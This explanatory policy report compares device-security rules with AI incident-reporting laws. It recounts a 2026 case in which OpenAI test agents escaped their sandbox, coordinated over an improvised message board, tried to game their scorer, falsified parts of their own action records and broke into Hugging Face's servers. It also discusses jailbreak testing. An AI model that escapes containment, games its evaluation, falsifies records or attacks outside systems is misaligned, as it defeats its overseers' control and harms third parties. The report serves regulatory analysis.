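In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a journalist at Wired, was driving it. Fiat Chrysler soon recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. That month US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the SPY Car Act, which would have led to federal cybersecurity standards for cars, but Congress never passed it.

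The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum writes rules that many countries share, eventually issued a binding rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* dates the original text to January 2021, five and a half years after the hack. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The United States, where the hack happened, managed the recall without a new law. It has not adopted the regulation and keeps its own vehicle safety standards, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* notes. The hack may have helped to persuade officials elsewhere, but the long gap makes it hard to call it the cause.

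Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for finding, assessing and treating security risks during development, production and the years when the car is on the road, rather than banning a particular flaw. According to itemis' *UNECE R155*, a new vehicle type can't be approved or sold in the EU without evidence of such a system. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which handles approvals in the UK, calls the approach "audit based". Its staff assess the manufacturer's management system and interview people.

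Failing to comply can keep a car off the market. AUTOCRYPT's *Cybersecurity Management System for UNECE Regulation 155* reports that Porsche decided to drop the combustion-engined 718 Boxster and Cayman in certain countries because they did not meet the regulation. AUTOCRYPT sells compliance services, but it was describing Porsche's own announcement.

### Banning a flaw or auditing a process

| Rule | Main demand | What an official can check |
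|---|---|---|
| UK password rule | Each password is unique to the unit or set by the user | The passwords on a few units, and how the company generates them |
| UN Regulation 155 | The company manages security risks throughout a vehicle's life | Records, procedures and interviews, followed by approval of the vehicle type |

The password rule is cheap to follow and enforce, and a company can't easily argue about what it means. But attackers can switch to other methods. Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords "a first step" and expected later attacks to use software flaws. The router attack of November 2016 had already done so. Reaper, a botnet discovered in October 2017, also used them, and the British review described it before the government had finished its code. By the time the UK's ban took effect, attackers had been using software flaws for more than seven years.

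A company with a working security process should notice such a change and respond to it. But an auditor mainly sees the process, and a manufacturer can keep good records, hold the right meetings and still sell a car with a serious flaw that nobody found. Audits also require skilled staff at both the manufacturer and the auditor. That expense is easier to justify for a car than for a cheap camera, so it makes sense that the UK exempts motor vehicles from its rules for connected products.

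A law can also combine the two approaches. California's law sets a general duty and gives one specific example of how to meet it, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires risk assessments and bans known exploitable vulnerabilities.

### Whether the rules made products safer

Attack figures do not look encouraging. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that devices with default logins remain exposed on the internet. It also cites data from the internet company Cloudflare showing that Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in early 2025.

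This is weak evidence that the laws failed. They apply to products on sale, so an insecure camera bought in 2015 can stay online for as long as it works. None of the password laws described here applies to devices sold in Brazil, Colombia or Vietnam, which together accounted for 41.5% of early Mirai infections. Britain's rule had also been in force for less than a year when Cloudflare collected its data.

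A fairer test would be to compare devices first sold in the UK before and after April 2024 by counting how many in each group still accept a factory login that other units share. Researchers could also compare the results with those for similar devices in a country without the rule. British ministers have to publish their first review of the regulations by the end of April 2029, and that review would be a good place for this comparison.

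Mirai shrank from about 300,000 devices to 100,000 by late February 2017, before any of these laws existed. The number of infected devices on Telefónica's network in Colombia dropped by 98.5%, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some network operators had stepped in. Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers quickly after the November attack because it could update them automatically. For this reason, Bursztein wanted automatic updates to be compulsory, but the UK regulations only require companies to publish how long they will provide updates.

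### What could carry over to AI

Shared default passwords are a flaw with one known cause, which a factory can remove permanently by giving each unit a different password. An inspector can find the flaw by comparing two cameras. Jailbreaks have no single cause and no similarly quick check, and blocking one can make a model less useful, as happened with Fable 5.

A jailbreak that anyone can copy from the internet is AI's closest equivalent to a default password. UK AISI used a publicly known weakness to break one system in 10 minutes. A regulator could keep a collection of published jailbreaks and require every capable model on sale to resist them. The test would take little effort and would catch the most careless developers. It would have the same limit as the password ban, because attackers would reword their prompts. Developers would also have to repeat the test after every update.

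The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would work badly if legislators copied it word for word for AI models, because a strict reading could take every current model off the market. A narrower rule could require developers to fix any known jailbreak that an independent tester has rated as severe.

Consumer rules also assume that the customer wants the product to be secure. California's SB 327 states that makers have no duty to stop owners from modifying their own devices. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often the customer, so telling buyers how long the safeguards will get updates would not discourage misuse. This disclosure could help against prompt injection, where the customer is usually a victim.

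The British duty to publish a contact for security reports should carry over to AI almost unchanged. The company must tell people who report a problem when they will get an acknowledgement and further updates, and it can't demand personal information before showing them how to report. An AI developer could easily do the same for jailbreaks. This duty is separate from any duty to report incidents to the government.

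Audits like those under Regulation 155 are also promising, because they don't require anyone to prove that a model is secure. An auditor could ask who decides whether a model is ready, what happens when a tester objects, and how long the company took to deal with its last ten serious reports. The EU already asks the largest developers for some of this evidence in its Code of Practice. UN Regulation 156, a companion rule, applies the same kind of audit to software updates. Under an AI equivalent, auditors would check that a developer repeats its jailbreak tests whenever it changes a model or classifier.

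Approving each model before sale, as governments do with types of car, would be harder. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI's attack, so an approval could go out of date within weeks. Officials would have to decide which changes need a new approval.

Recalls would be easier in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for everyone at once, whereas Jeep owners had to get the new software into their cars. That only helps once officials accept the repair, as the Fable 5 case showed. A downloaded model is out of its maker's reach, much like the cameras that Mirai infected. Network operators seem to have helped with the cameras, and the nearest equivalents for open models are the sites that distribute them and the cloud companies that run them.

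## Duties to report security and AI incidents

British law requires device manufacturers to publish a contact so that outsiders can report security flaws. Incident reporting laws require companies to tell the government after something has gone wrong. The United States passed such a law for cyberattacks in 2022, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since given AI developers similar duties. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's law had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

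### From SolarWinds to the 2022 law

In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. US officials learned of the campaign that December because the security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the intrusion and chose to report it.

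In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 five days after the shutdown. It directed agencies to change their contracts to require their IT service providers to report incidents. That suited the SolarWinds case, but Colonial did not supply IT services to agencies. The Transportation Security Administration used existing powers to make pipeline operators report attacks, but extending that duty to critical infrastructure in general required an act of Congress.

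Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns that arose after both attacks and became more urgent when Russia invaded Ukraine. Operators will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

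Companies do not yet have to report cyber incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), because the duty depends on a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not issued. Congress set the reporting deadlines but left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law covers. Companies objected that CISA's draft covered too many firms and would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting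 review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

State legislators avoided this delay in their AI laws by defining an incident in the statute itself, and they defined it very narrowly.

### How the AI laws define an incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

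- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that deceives its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer relies on. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

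A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

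The first three kinds of incident require somebody to have suffered harm already. Only the fourth can give the state an early warning.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's text, but gives developers less time to report. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and a duty to also report incidents that developers reasonably suspect, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

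Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also copies the definition, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death can be enough. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

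| Rule | Usual deadline | When the time starts | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (once the final rule applies) | 72 hours | Company reasonably believes an incident has happened | 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has happened | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
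| EU Code of Practice | 15 days | Developer learns that its model was involved | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |

The reports can be very short. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests.

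### A jailbreak with no known harm

If a researcher tells a developer about a jailbreak that nobody is known to have misused, as Amazon did with Fable 5, none of these laws would require the developer to report it. Nobody has touched the model's weights or been hurt. The fourth category doesn't apply either, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak the user deceives the model.

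Some jailbreaks would probably fall outside the American definition even if they led to a disaster. GAO's investigators got chatbots to help plan an attack with a homemade bomb. If someone carried out such a plan and killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough. But a conventional bomb is not normally considered a chemical weapon, the model would not have carried out the attack itself, and it would have done what its user asked. It would be a stretch to argue that the jailbroken model had evaded its developer's control. The EU's definition would fit much better, because it requires only that the incident led to a death.

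SB 53's opening findings give a reason to want earlier reports. They describe timely reporting as a way to keep officials informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", which is difficult if most reports come after an injury. But a duty to report every jailbreak would produce the flood of reports that companies warned CISA about. Most jailbreaks are trivial, and a state office with a few specialists could miss an important one among them.

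Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing which incidents developers must report by how much the government would learn from them. They would include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The law could then require a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed report only for the worst. A universal jailbreak of a well-defended model would clearly qualify. Amazon's finding is less clear, since it exposed a failure of the safeguards but involved only known and planted flaws. Legislators could also set the reporting threshold on a severity scale, provided that someone other than the developer rated each incident.

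### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

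Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
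| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents start reaching the internet through another flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by using passwords and access keys they found exposed online and by exploiting flaws in the systems. They gained high-level control of some of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

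The independent evaluator METR then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

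Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They expected the scorer to also check how they had produced the answers, but OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so they probably could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

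The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, but only on a small scale.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, points out that this left unanswered what the company knew and when.

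### Whether the law covered the break-in

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been physically injured, so only the fourth category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out the models' hacking skill, not to prompt an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the financial damage was limited and mass harm seemed remote.

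METR's findings, published 16 days after Snow spoke, make the first condition much easier to meet, because an agent that falsifies its own records is using deception against the company that monitors it. The third condition could also be met. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and these agents did both. The behaviour only has to show that the risk of a catastrophe has risen, so the attack itself need not have been catastrophic. Snow's answer was reasonable given what the public knew on 10 August, but by the end of the month a court could plausibly have disagreed.

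A company has to work through all this before it knows whether it must file a report of a few lines. Arnold and Llerena object that these conditions require a company to already have the information that reports are supposed to produce.

The EU's rules fit the incident better. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly covers cyberattacks. The company established on 20 July that its models were probably involved, so a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI could have argued that the research model was never on the European market, but that argument would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The Commission could not have punished a late report before 2 August, when its enforcement powers began.

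CIRCIA requires the victim to report, which would have produced a report sooner in this case. Hugging Face announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything, and had already told the police. Whether the final rule will cover a company like Hugging Face depends on how CISA defines critical infrastructure operators. The AI laws are still necessary, because a victim may not know which developer's model attacked it. If OpenAI had not disclosed its role, outsiders might not have learned that the attack came from a company's own test.

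### How officials read it

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented their AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down, slow or suspend models trained with at least $100 million of computing. Penalties could reach $20 million a day (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). The bill would also let the government order a shutdown or restrict a risky model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

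In California, the break-in revived an argument about SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required a kill switch and yearly outside audits. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but has now asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

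Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This reading differs from Lieu's. If the attack was foreseeable, the fault lies in how OpenAI ran its tests, and the early alerts will be important evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of those alerts "could have triggered an earlier response".

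The Federal Trade Commission treated AI safety as a consumer protection matter. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, and it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The inquiry covers more than the Hugging Face attack, in which Anthropic had no part. But a subpoena can obtain internal records that a short incident report or METR's voluntary investigation could not. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

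### Whether hype misled the regulators

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks Washington was responding to OpenAI's version of events. In her account, the company presented its failure of control as proof of how capable its models are, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She says critics who warn that the models are too powerful then repeat the company's sales pitch. A kill switch is meant to address that fear, but in her view the real problem was that OpenAI disabled its safeguards, set up its test environment badly and had no outside oversight. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal red-teaming. She also warns that a poor rule is hard to remove once companies have adapted to it, and gives website cookie notices as an example.

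Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI and METR published reports that largely support her criticism of the company. OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to the test and let the test continue. The company resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board.

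They give less support to her conclusion that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The agents got out through a flaw unknown even to the software's maker. Hundreds of them organised themselves, and some joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. A better test environment would have made the escape harder, but the agents would still have been inclined to try. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for commercial reasons, so regulators have grounds to ask how a model behaves as well as how its developer contains it.

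Klonick also overstates the gap in the law when she writes that most AI rules don't apply to models a company uses internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The Kill Switch Act includes incident reporting, one of the measures she recommends.

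Her argument about the switch itself is stronger. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June without any new law, and they advised against it. During the attack of 11 to 13 July, nobody at the company knew there was anything to switch off.

An earlier report might have helped more. If New York's 72-hour deadline had been in force, and the definition had covered agents taking over a company's internal systems, a report on the discovery of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. For the New York report to help, someone in a state office would still have had to understand it and call OpenAI within those three days.
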